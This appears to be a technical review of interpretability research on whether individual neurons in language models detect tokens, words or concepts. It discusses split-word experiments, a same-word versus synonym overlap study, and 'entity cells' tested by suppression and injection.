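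One possible source of the shared shift is that the model processes split words as misspellings. Zheng and colleagues prompted the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat a retokenised word, and the models succeeded 90.8 and 92.0 per cent of the time, respectively. The models were then given a misspelled word in standard tokens and a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens, and had to pick the misspelled one. They were right 48.2 and 55.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. A neuron that responds to careless spelling might therefore respond to any retokenised text. To control for this, a study should split words both in sentences with the concept and in those without it.

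### How models rebuild words from pieces

Gurnee and colleagues' work on Pythia had suggested that early layers assemble words out of tokens. Two papers from 2024 studied this process in much more detail. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that are normally a single token and split them at random into two to five pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They placed the pieces after the 100 tokens that preceded the word in the original text. At each layer, they checked whether the state at the last piece was closer to the whole word's input vector than to the input vector of any other vocabulary entry.

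In Llama-2-7B, the match was frequent from layer 8 onwards and peaked at more than 80 per cent around layer 15. It held in at least one layer for 93.2 per cent of the words. When the researchers introduced typos instead, the peak was only about 40 per cent.

The model can identify the word only at its last piece, because at " prob" the text could still continue as "problem". Kaplan and colleagues found that attention from the last piece to the earlier one is unusually strong in the first few layers and then drops. They also found that MLPs write the whole word into the residual stream. For words ending in "-ing", "-ion" or "-est", split just before the suffix, removing the few MLP outputs that matched the whole word cut the recovery rate from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

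Rebuilding the word also affects how well the model can use it. When the researchers split country names in two and asked for each country's capital, Llama-2-7B answered 88 per cent correctly, compared with 95 per cent for unsplit names. Removing the MLP outputs that matched the country's name reduced its accuracy to 41 per cent, while random removals reduced it to 74 per cent.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, studied what happens to the pieces of a word or name that spans several tokens. Llama-2-7B divides "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything useful. They trained linear classifiers to identify the current token and its neighbours from the hidden state. At the last token of a long word or a name, the classifiers' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, both for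 that token and for the earlier pieces. Accuracy did not drop this way at the " Star" in "Star Wars", because the name is not complete there.

A neuron, like a linear classifier, reads the stream through a weighted sum. If a linear classifier can't find "astern" in the state at the end of "northeastern", a neuron in the same layer probably can't detect it there either. However, the classifiers were trained on tokens of all kinds, so they may have missed a signal that exists only at the ends of words.

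In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) narrowed down where the assembly takes place. They compared Llama-2-7B's state at the last piece of a split word with its state for the whole token, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction) in layer 30 of 32. The similarity was 0.91 for " po" + "or", which counts as successful assembly, and 0.48 for " err" + "or", which counts as a failure.

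Since these two splits have the same last piece, any difference between them must come from the first piece through attention. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful word to the failed one closed 53 per cent of the gap on average, so the model's later state moved about halfway towards "poor" although the input was "error". For pairs with the same first piece, such as " fo" + "lder" and " fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53 per cent. So attention brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

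Busigin and Pinter found the same two steps in twelve models, but the number of layers needed to close most of the gap varied. It took one to five layers in models that encode positions by rotation, such as the Llama models, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position, such as GPT-2.

These numbers don't necessarily contradict Kaplan and colleagues' peak at layer 15 in the same Llama model, because the two papers measured different things. Busigin and Pinter measured when the state contains enough information for later layers to produce the word, while Kaplan and colleagues measured when the state itself resembles the word's input vector, which can happen much later. Neither measurement directly shows when a particular neuron can recognise the word.

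Splitting text into single characters is the most extreme case. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, counted an original token as recovered if it was among the five closest vocabulary entries at any position. In its best layer, Gemma-2-9B recovered about 96 per cent of the tokens in four sets of questions, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51 to 55 per cent. Blocking attention between the characters of a token in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models tested. Random splits gave similar patterns. Longer tokens were harder to recover, especially for Qwen, which recovered 86 per cent of two-character tokens but 39 per cent of those with five or more characters. This matters for a study of names because most names are long.

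### Where to read the neuron

If a researcher splits " Paris" into " Par" and "is" but still measures a neuron's activation at the first token, the model has seen only " Par", which could also begin " Parker". Even a perfect neuron for the city might not activate there, so the researcher has to measure at "is" instead.

Models themselves appear to use the last piece in this way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified attention heads that help copy a whole word from earlier in the text, and found that these heads attend mainly to the word's last token. Disabling them damaged translation but not the copying of random tokens.

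Moving the read position creates a new risk, because the neuron might respond to the piece "is". Splitting "Tennis" so that it also ends in "is" would provide a control. If the neuron is active on both words, it is not detecting the city. The surrounding sentence should also contain no other clue to the city, since a mention of the Eiffel Tower could activate a neuron for Paris even without the name.

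### Why a neuron may fail

A neuron that stops firing when a word is split into different tokens may be a token detector, or it may be in a layer too early for the model to have reassembled the word. Most of the single-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 are in the first two layers, before this reassembly happens. Retokenisation should stop most of them from firing, and it would be correct to call those neurons token detectors. But it would probably also stop any other neuron in those layers whose input depends on the whole word.

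Arora and colleagues traced a multilingual "capital" neuron in layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B. If a researcher split " capital" into " cap" and "ital", the neuron might not fire, only because the model had not yet combined the pieces by that layer. It would then fail the retokenisation test despite passing a translation test, and the translation test would be the better guide to whether it detects a concept.

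Some splits also fail in every layer, and it is hard to guess which. Busigin and Pinter found that " ad" + "vanced" works well but " advance" + "d" does not, although the second looks more natural to a person. After " advance" + "d", Llama-2-7B predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". We should therefore not expect a neuron for progress to respond to this split.

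A study can check for this problem by comparing the state at the last piece with the state for the unsplit word in the layer just before the neuron, over several splits. Busigin and Pinter also provide an early warning. They found a single direction in the hidden state, at layer 2 of Llama-2-7B, that predicts whether a split will succeed. On words in running text it ranked a successful split above a failed one 97 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. (They excluded the middle 60 per cent of cases, so the figure would be lower for all splits.)

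The check needs a single token for the whole word, which " Paris" has but many names lack. For words that the vocabulary always splits, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into a prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. Llama-2-7B failed to repeat 22.6 per cent of these words, whichever layer the hidden state came from. A neuron may therefore fail to respond to a rare name only because the model never forms a single representation of that name.

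### What a pass rules out

Suppose the neuron does keep firing. Then it does not depend on the one token " Paris", and if it passes with several different splits, it does not depend on one fixed sequence of tokens either. It may still depend on the word. Once the model has rebuilt "Paris", the state at "is" is close to the state that the single token would have produced:

$$h^{\text{split}} \approx h^{\text{whole}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad a_i^{\text{split}} \approx a_i^{\text{whole}}$$

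This holds for most neurons in that layer, whatever they detect. Imagine a neuron C in layer 15 that responds to the assembled word "Paris". It would fire on " Par" + "is" just as a neuron for the city would, but it would also fire on the first name of Paris Hilton. In later layers, almost any neuron that responds to the original word should pass, so passing is mainly evidence that the model reassembled the word. Only a same-word test or a change of wording can distinguish neuron C from a neuron for the city.

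The reading of a result therefore depends on whether the model has rebuilt the word by the time the neuron receives it:

| State of the word at the neuron's layer | Neuron still fires | Neuron stops firing |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt | It follows the word or its meaning | It may depend on a remaining trace of the original token, or react to the unusual split |
| Not rebuilt | It may follow one of the pieces or the context | The test is inconclusive |

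The choice of model also matters, particularly if a study ablates neurons and measures the effect on the model's answers. Across 20 benchmarks, Zheng and colleagues found that when text was split into tokens at random, the instruction-trained Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4 per cent of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7 per cent and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1 per cent. On one set of difficult science questions, OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 77.0 to 39.6 per cent. With so many answers already wrong before ablation, it is hard to tell what effect the ablation has. Base models are worse in this respect because they often continue retokenised text with garbled words, even though they recognise the words they were given. Their activations may still be usable.

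A limited literature search found no study that retokenises its inputs and reports how individual neurons respond. Jain and colleagues compared whole hidden states, and Yang and colleagues leave the neurons that rebuild words to future work. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier research reporting early-layer neurons that fire at the last token of long words and famous names. These neurons would be good first candidates, because splitting the names at different points would show whether a neuron responds to the name itself or only to one particular sequence of tokens.

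## Same word or same meaning: a comparison across nine models

Same-word and synonym tests can separate a word from its meaning where retokenisation cannot. Ait Hou and Hwa applied both tests to ordinary English words in nine models. They started by asking why many neurons respond to two or more unrelated concepts. A neuron that responds to both lenders and riversides may simply be responding to the word "bank", whereas the usual explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a model represents more concepts in its activations than it has neurons.

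### Four kinds of sentence pair

The study compares pairs of sentences that share a word, a meaning, both or neither. These are invented examples of each kind:

| Shared | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Word and meaning | She borrowed money from the **bank** | He opened an account at the **bank** |
| Word only | She borrowed money from the **bank** | They tied the boat up at the river **bank** |
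| Meaning only | She borrowed money from the **bank** | He repaid the loan to the **lender** |
| Neither | She borrowed money from the **bank** | He played a tune on the **piano** |

The second row is a same-word test and the third is a synonym test. If neurons mostly respond to meaning, the "bank" and "lender" sentences in the third row should activate more similar sets of neurons than the two "bank" sentences in the second row.

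The real sentences come from SemCor, a collection of 1960s American texts in which annotators marked the dictionary sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa chose 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different senses and 5 to 15 sentences for each sense. They left out verbs such as "have" and "get", whose senses differ more in grammar than in meaning. The synonyms come from WordNet, the dictionary database that SemCor's sense labels come from. Of the 407 words, 251 had a synonym that appeared often enough in SemCor to use.

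The nine models are two sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia, two of LLaMA-2, BERT and ELECTRA, and they range from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. BERT and ELECTRA use the text on both sides of a word, while the other seven use only the text before it. The researchers recorded MLP neuron activations at the last token of the target word in each sentence, then compared the two sentences' activations in each layer, mainly by cosine similarity.

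### The lexical contribution ratio

To summarise the four overlaps in one number, the paper defines a *lexical contribution ratio*:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{O_{\text{word}} - O_{\text{meaning}}}{O_{\text{both}} - O_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $O$ is the average overlap for one kind of pair. The ratio is positive when a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning, and negative when it produces less.

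Suppose that 100 neurons are active on any given sentence. Twenty of them are active whatever the word is, 30 are active on "bank" in any sense, 10 are active on any mention of a lender, and the other 40 vary from sentence to sentence. If we measure overlap as the fraction of active neurons that two sentences have in common, the four overlaps are 0.60 for both, 0.50 for the word only, 0.30 for the meaning only and 0.20 for neither. The ratio is

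$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.30}{0.60 - 0.20} = 0.5$$

A ratio of 0.5 may sound as if word and meaning matter equally, but in this example the word contributes three times as much (30 neurons against 10). If $W$ is the overlap that a shared word adds and $M$ is the overlap that a shared meaning adds, then

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{W - M}{W + M}, \qquad \frac{W}{W+M} = \frac{1 + R_{\text{lex}}}{2}$$

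so the two contributions are equal when the ratio is 0, and the word accounts for everything when it is 1.

This reading requires the two contributions to be additive, with no extra overlap when word and meaning are both shared. Ait Hou and Hwa checked this and found a discrepancy of less than 0.04 in every model. That is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but some overlaps are small too. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average overlap was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning, and the ratio was 0.45, so the denominator was only about 0.09, small enough for a discrepancy near 0.04 to matter.

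There is also some evidence that the contributions of a word and its use don't simply add. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) found, in six models, that part of the hidden state at a word depends on the particular combination of the word and the class it is used in. The preceding context alone explained only 8 to 21 per cent of that part in the deepest layer. The ratio is therefore only a rough guide to the size of each contribution. We can still test whether a shared word produces more overlap than a shared meaning, because that comparison doesn't depend on additivity.

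### Results across layers and models

In all nine models, pairs that shared only a word overlapped more than pairs that shared only a meaning (p < 0.001). Overlap was highest for pairs that shared both and lowest for pairs that shared neither. The order was the same when the researchers counted which neurons were active instead of using cosine similarity, and when they looked at attention head outputs.

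In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, with a small rise on the way. If the contributions are additive, a shared word matters about six and a half times as much as a shared meaning in the first layer and almost twice as much in the last. The larger models show a similar overall decline. LLaMA-2-13B starts at 0.91 and falls as low as 0.25, although it climbs back to 0.48 about halfway through.

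Later layers mix in context of every kind, which reduces the overlap between two uses of a word even when its meaning is the same. The decline therefore doesn't have to mean that the model is sorting out the senses of ambiguous words. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that a word's representations in different sentences become less alike in higher layers of GPT-2, BERT and the older model ELMo. The words that varied most included "and", "of" and "the", which have few senses to sort out.

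Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the analysis on 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia to check whether the age of the SemCor texts explained the result. A shared word again produced more overlap than a shared meaning at every layer of the three models tested. They describe GPT-2's values as closely matching the earlier ones, but the ratio ran from 0.98 to 0.57, ending about twice as high as on SemCor. The direction of the result seems reliable, but its size depends on the words and texts.

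### Comparison with raw token embeddings

A left-to-right model begins with the same vector for " bank" in every sentence, so some of the overlap between two uses of the word exists before any processing. To see how much, the researchers calculated the ratio from the raw token embeddings. There, two uses of the same token have an overlap of 1 whatever they mean, so the ratio depends only on how the similarity between synonyms compares with that between unrelated words. The ratio was 0.71 for GPT-2.

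The first MLP layer has a ratio of 0.74, and the paper takes the increase over the raw embeddings as evidence that the network amplifies the word's effect instead of just inheriting it. All six left-to-right models show an increase. It is 0.10 in LLaMA-2-13B, but only 0.02 or 0.03 in the other five. In BERT and ELECTRA, the ratio in the first layer is already lower than in the raw embeddings.

Even in GPT-2, the ratio drops to 0.63 in the second layer and stays below the embedding value in every later layer. The simplest reading is that most of the effect is already present in the token embedding, the first MLP layer may strengthen it slightly, and later layers weaken it but don't remove it.

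The researchers also examined *sparse autoencoder features*, which are directions in a model's activations found by a separate network, trained in the hope that each direction will have a single meaning. Of the features active on ambiguous words, 18 to 36 per cent responded to both senses alike. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* that such features separate the senses better in deeper layers and in attention outputs.

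### Which neurons distinguish the senses

To study individual neurons rather than whole layers, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated Cohen's $d$ between each neuron's activations on the two senses of a word. They call its absolute value the *sense selectivity index*. A neuron is *sense-selective* for a word if its index is above 2, and *sense-blind* if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median.

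The paper calls these the usual thresholds for large and small effects, but 2 is far stricter than the conventional 0.8. For a typical word, less than 1 per cent of GPT-2's neurons pass it, or about 22 to 27 of the 3,072 in each layer. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 roughly doubles the number.

Some of these neurons could be due to chance. If activations were normally distributed, a neuron with no sensitivity to meaning would score above 2 about 1.3 per cent of the time with five sentences per sense, the smallest number in the data. That is more than the share the researchers observed. With ten sentences per sense, close to the average, the rate falls to about 3 in 10,000. Most of the selective neurons are therefore probably not due to chance, but those for words with few sentences are doubtful.

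The researchers wanted to find word detectors without using the sense labels, because using them could make the argument circular. For each word, they ranked neurons by how steady their activation was across all sentences with the word, multiplied by how much stronger it was on that word than on others. They called the top-ranked neurons *form detectors*. In GPT-2, 67.3 per cent of the form detectors were sense-blind and only 0.1 per cent were sense-selective. The ranking yields a fixed number of form detectors for every word, so it can't be used to count token detectors as the OPT study did.

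The second figure is less informative than it looks, because the ranking would exclude a neuron for distinguishing between a word's senses, even though the researchers never used a sense label. The steadiness score is one minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on financial uses of "bank" and 0 on river uses, with equal numbers of each. Its mean and standard deviation are both 2, so its score is zero.

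The first figure, however, may understate how many form detectors ignore meaning. With ten sentences per sense, a neuron that ignored meaning completely would score below 0.5 only about 72 per cent of the time, because of random variation. The 67.3 per cent observed is therefore close to what we'd expect if nearly all the form detectors ignored meaning.

### What groups of neurons reveal about meaning

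Next, the researchers trained simple classifiers to identify a word's sense from the activations of a group of neurons. The classifiers were 91.1 per cent accurate with sense-selective neurons, 68.9 per cent with random neurons and 41.9 per cent with sense-blind neurons. Classifiers using any of the three groups could identify the word itself about 85 per cent of the time, so the sense-selective neurons also carry information about the word.

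The contrast between 91.1 and 41.9 per cent is probably exaggerated. Each classifier was trained on all the sentences except one and tested on that one, but the paper describes no separate set of sentences for choosing the neurons. If the test sentence was also used to choose the neurons that separate the senses, the accuracy for those neurons will be too high. The same problem can push the sense-blind group below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two equally common senses. These neurons were chosen because their averages for the two senses were nearly equal. Leaving out a sentence moves the average for its sense slightly away from it, which can make the classifier favour the other sense.

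A second experiment, on the 20 nouns from Wikipedia, found a much smaller gap. The quarter of GPT-2's neurons with the highest selectivity identified the sense 89.8 per cent of the time, compared with 88.3 per cent for all the neurons together and 83.6 per cent for the sense-blind neurons. The last figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that sense-blind neurons carry almost no information about meaning, but it doesn't show that they carry much, because always guessing a word's most common sense might also score well.

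Fewer than 1 in 100 neurons pass the strict threshold, yet a random group of neurons identifies the word's sense much better than guessing. Much of the information about meaning may be spread across neurons that each respond to it only weakly.

### Ablation and editing

To test whether sense-selective neurons affect the output, Ait Hou and Hwa replaced their activations at the target word with the average over the data set. They did this for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group, and measured the change in *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts a text better:

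| Neurons ablated | Change for sense A | Change for sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The paper reports that ablating selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific to one sense as ablating sense-blind neurons, but this figure averages two very different results. Ablating the neurons for sense B has a clear effect. Ablating those for sense A raises perplexity on that sense by 0.55, a smaller change than the 0.64 decrease from ablating random neurons.

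The researchers also measured how much ablation changed the model's whole set of next-word probabilities. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective neurons had three to five times as much effect as ablating the other groups. At 12 and 13 billion parameters, this fell to between 1.2 and 2.1 times. The changes themselves were tiny, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 or less. The researchers used the 70-billion-parameter model only for the overlap comparison and did not classify or ablate its neurons, so we don't know whether the contrast shrinks further at that size.

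Choosing neurons by sense also helped slightly with editing. The researchers used ROME, a method for rewriting one association in a model's MLP weights, to change a prediction about one sense of a word, and measured how well the edit preserved the other sense. Ordinary edits had a selectivity score of 0.519. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the score to 0.540, and restricting it to sense-blind neurons lowered it to 0.512. The 0.021 improvement over ordinary edits is statistically reliable but too small to solve the problem of unwanted side effects.

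*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion for a different editing method. In its tests, an edit changed the model's top answer to 56.6 per cent of unrelated questions with similar wording and 49.3 per cent of those with different wording.

Ait Hou and Hwa claim only that sense-blind neurons are not evidence of superposition. They accept that these neurons may be useful to the model, and suggest that they carry an early representation of the word, before the model has determined which sense applies. This is plausible, but a neuron that helps the model recognise "bank" at that stage is still a word detector, not a concept neuron.

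### Could some neurons still follow meaning?

The overlap results don't rule out real concept neurons. In the invented example above, ten neurons respond to lenders under any name, but the ratio is still 0.5 because three times as many respond to the word. Adding more word detectors would raise the ratio without changing those ten.

Overlap can also be high when a small difference is important, because two fairly similar hidden states can lead to quite different predictions. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the hidden states at words with two meanings. In Llama-3.2-3B, the typical cosine distance between the two uses rose from 0.48 in the early layers to 0.55 in the middle ones, then fell back to 0.48. When the researchers copied a late-layer state from one sentence into the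 other, about 95 per cent of the ten most likely next words matched the predictions for the sentence it came from. The copied state carries grammar and other context as well as the word's sense, so the switch isn't due to meaning alone.

Some single neurons separate word senses very well. In the homograph sets that Suau and colleagues used, where every sentence contains the same keyword, GPT-2 Large had a unit with an average precision of at least 0.985 for 10 of 297 concepts. Few such units were in the first layers, as we'd expect if early neurons mostly respond to particular words. However, the study used each unit's highest activation anywhere in the sentence, so a unit that seemed to recognise river banks might have been responding to the word "river".

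Ait Hou and Hwa avoid that problem by reading every neuron at the target word, but a sense-selective neuron may still depend on nearby words. GPT-2 has neurons that respond to the previous token, and one that detects " river" would separate "river bank" from "savings bank". More importantly, the sense selectivity index uses only sentences that contain the ambiguous word, so a neuron that responds to "bank" in its financial sense but never to "lender" would receive a high score. The researchers tested synonyms on whole layers and did not check whether the same individual neurons passed both tests.

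### How synonyms and the read position affect the result

The synonym test is also somewhat biased, because synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. A lender, for example, may be a bank, a pawnbroker or a friend. When the researchers replace a word with its synonym, they also change the meaning slightly, which lowers the overlap for a shared meaning and raises the ratio.

To deal with missing synonyms, they calculated a second ratio for all 407 words:

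$$R_{\text{no-syn}} = \frac{O_{\text{word}} - O_{\text{neither}}}{O_{\text{both}} - O_{\text{neither}}}$$

This version also avoids the problem of inexact synonyms, because it estimates the effect of meaning from two uses of the same word. Its value in the invented example is 0.75, which is the word's share of the combined contribution. It followed the same pattern across layers as the original ratio, so the decline with depth at least doesn't depend on the choice of synonyms.

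In a separate check, the gap between $O_{\text{both}}$ and $O_{\text{word}}$ did not differ significantly between the 251 words that had synonyms and the 156 that did not. But that gap measures how much a change of meaning matters when the word stays the same, so the check can't show whether the effect of the word itself was typical in the 251 words.

The read position creates a more serious bias because, as with "Paris Hilton", a left-to-right model has not yet processed a clue that follows the word. One of Scott and colleagues' sentences, "The bank of the river was muddy", has this problem. Ait Hou and Hwa did not require the clue to come before the word, so some of their same-word overlap probably occurs because the model had not yet reached the clue.

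BERT can use clues on both sides of the word, and its ratio falls to 0.21 in the last layer, compared with 0.29 for GPT-2. This fits the idea that clues after the word inflate the ratio in left-to-right models, which cannot use them, although BERT differs from GPT-2 in other ways too. These clues are unlikely to explain the whole result, since BERT's ratio stays above zero.

Reading the representation at the word's own position favours word identity in BERT too, because the input there is the word itself. Rizwan and colleagues' main experiment avoids this by using either the last token of a text or an average over all its tokens. They compared a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that reused much of the wording but meant something different. A model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the third. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 made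 errors at every depth, though fewer in the later layers. Even models trained to compare meanings had trouble when the third sentence changed only a detail, such as a colour or who did what to whom.

Shared wording therefore affects a model's hidden states well beyond the shared word. These results again concern whole states, so they can't rule out individual neurons that follow meaning. To find such neurons, a study could test each neuron in all four conditions. For example, a neuron for financial banks should respond to "bank" and "lender" in texts about loans, and stay inactive on river banks and pianos. Ait Hou and Hwa's sentences would already allow this test for many of the 251 words with synonyms. Preferably, the study would use different sentences to select the neurons and to test them.

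## Neurons for named people and places

Ordinary synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, which weakened the synonym test on "bank" and "lender". Names largely avoid this problem. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" refer to the same man and share no words, so a neuron for him should respond to both names. "Georgia" can mean a country or an American state, and a neuron for either place should distinguish between the two uses.

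### Concept cells in the human brain

The idea that a neuron should recognise a person in any form comes from brain research. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) recounts a 1969 lecture in which the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told a mocking story about a surgeon who deletes the one cell that stands for a patient's mother, erasing all memory of her, and then goes looking for "grandmother cells". The story combines the claim that the cell responds to one person only with the claim that knowledge of that person depends on the cell, and each claim needs separate evidence.

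*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) describes neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to very different pictures of the same thing. *Single-Cell Recognition Research Finds a Halle Berry Neuron* (2005) gives two examples. One neuron responded to the actress Halle Berry, to Berry in costume as Catwoman, and to the letters of her name. Another responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple and to the text "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower".

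A photograph and a written name have no visual details in common, so a detector for a particular shape could not respond to both. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes a report from later experiments of a neuron that fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. According to Neuroscience News' *Hippocampal Cells Track Pronouns to Link Them With People*, such cells also respond to "he" or "she" when the pronoun refers to the person the cell responds to.

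These neurons are not perfectly specific. The Winfrey neuron responded a little to Whoopi Goldberg, and *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that a well-known "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. So an occasional response to a closely associated person would not disqualify a neuron in a language model from being a concept neuron.

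For a model that reads only text, the closest substitutes for the photograph are an unrelated alias, a name in another script, a description or a pronoun.

### Choosing an entity cell

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for grandmother cells in seven language models: Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version, Qwen3-8B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B. They call an MLP neuron an *entity cell* if it responds to text about one entity and its output adds information about that entity to the residual stream. Their 200 entities come from PopQA, a collection of factual questions, and consist of 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 others, many of them film titles.

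For each entity, the researchers wrote prompts of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name, here " Trump". To put the neurons on a common scale, they also recorded them at the last token of 399 general prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and standardised each activation $a$ with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from those prompts:

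$$z = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The *stability score* then compares a neuron's average response to an entity's prompts with the variation between them:

$$S = \frac{\big(\text{mean of } z\big)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

The neuron with the highest score in any layer becomes the candidate cell for that entity. Qwen2.5-7B has about 530,000 neurons to choose from.

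The prompts for an entity vary the attribute but never the name. A neuron that responds to the token " Trump" and ignores everything else therefore gets nearly the same activation each time, which is exactly what the score rewards. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and in that case, leaving out $\epsilon$, the score is

$$S = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{2\,|z_1 - z_2|}$$

Suppose a word detector has standardised activations of 10.0 and 10.2, while a neuron that responds to Trump the person, and is slightly sensitive to context, has activations of 20 and 24. The word detector scores 1,020 and the person neuron 242, although the person neuron responds twice as strongly. The score alone therefore cannot be used to distinguish neurons that detect a name from neurons that respond to the entity it refers to, and where both exist, the name detector will tend to score higher.

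The score has two other possible weaknesses, but the results give some reassurance on both. The general prompts usually don't end in a name, so a neuron that responds to all names could score well. In practice, though, the 200 entities have 197 different top cells in Qwen2.5-7B. And with only two prompts, a neuron's activations might be close by luck. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that two prompts can make the choice unstable for individual entities. But when they repeated the procedure on the instruction-tuned version of the model, it picked the same neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, which lucky matches would not explain. (This agreement is no evidence that the cells follow entities, since further training could preserve word detectors just as well.)

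In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of the top cells are in layers 0 to 5 of 28. Yona and colleagues rightly stress that the architecture doesn't force this, because the ranking covers every layer, but the score favours early layers. At the end of "The origin of Donald Trump", an early neuron receives mostly the name. A later one also receives the effects of "origin", which changes from prompt to prompt, so its activation varies more and its score is lower. The score can't fully explain the early concentration, because the same procedure found top cells in a wider and deeper range of layers in the four models outside the Qwen family. Still, many word detectors are also in the first few layers, so the depth of these cells does not favour the entity explanation.

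### Suppressing and activating the cells

Yona and colleagues next tested the second half of the grandmother-cell idea, that knowledge of the entity depends on the cell. They multiplied a cell's activation by $\alpha$, lowering $\alpha$ from 1 to −3, and measured how well the model recalled facts. On their scale, 1 is normal recall, and the model's answers about unfamiliar names served as the baseline for no knowledge. At $\alpha = -3$, recall about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996.

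This "negative ablation" is a much stronger intervention than removing the neuron. If the neuron normally adds $a v$ to the stream, setting it to zero changes the stream by $-av$, while $\alpha = -3$ changes it by $-4av$. The model may be able to manage without the neuron's contribution and still fail when the change is four times as large. The result shows that the neuron can disrupt knowledge of Obama, but it doesn't show that the model needs the neuron for that knowledge.

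By the same criterion, 131 of the 200 cells passed as "trustworthy" because suppressing them reduced recall about the entity without disrupting the model generally. These included 26 of the 48 cells for people and 56 of the 82 for places. None of the 16 top cells in layer 0 passed. Many of those 16 are for names that end in a common or uninformative word, such as *Back to the Future*, *Doctor Who*, *Inside Out* and "Brussels Capital Region". One plausible explanation is that the score had selected neurons for the words "Future" or "Region", which have little influence on the model's recall of facts about the film or the city.

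The injection experiment worked in the other direction. The researchers replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the model's state at X to an average over many entities. They then changed one neuron $j$ in that state:

$$a_j \leftarrow m_j + \alpha\,(v_j - m_j)$$

Here $m_j$ is the neuron's average value, $v_j$ is now its usual value when the prompt names the entity, and $\alpha$ sets how far to move from $m_j$ towards or beyond $v_j$. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

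With the real names in place, the model answered 109 of 262 questions correctly by this standard. Injecting the entity's own neuron recovered 63.3 per cent of those 109 answers. Injecting a different entity's neuron recovered 1.8 per cent, the same as using the average state alone. Using several neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79.

These numbers are probably somewhat optimistic, as Yona and colleagues point out, because they chose the best $\alpha$ for each entity from nine values between 1 and 200. At 200, the neuron is far outside its normal range. But this selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 63.3 and 1.8 per cent. For many entities, a single early neuron can make this model answer as if a particular name were there.

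### Why this does not settle what triggers a cell

An entity cell is defined by both what activates the neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Injection tests only the second part, because the researchers set the activation themselves, bypassing the neuron's input weights. Suppression does depend on the neuron firing, but every question about Obama that suppression affected contained his name.

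A neuron could fire on the token " Obama" and output only the identity of that word. Reversing that output would hide the name from later layers, so the model would lose facts about Obama but keep those about Trump. Injecting that output at X would restore the name, and later layers would look up the answer as usual. Injecting the output of the neuron for " Trump" would not help. A pure word detector would therefore produce every result in the previous section. Such a neuron is plausible, since the work on split words found that MLPs in early layers write whole words into the stream.

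The results make some other explanations unlikely. A neuron that happened to be active at the name, or that removed information about the current token, as most of the OPT detectors do, would not recover answers. These neurons are also unlikely to promote the answer word directly, because nearly all of them are in the first six layers and the researchers selected them on prompts that contain no question.

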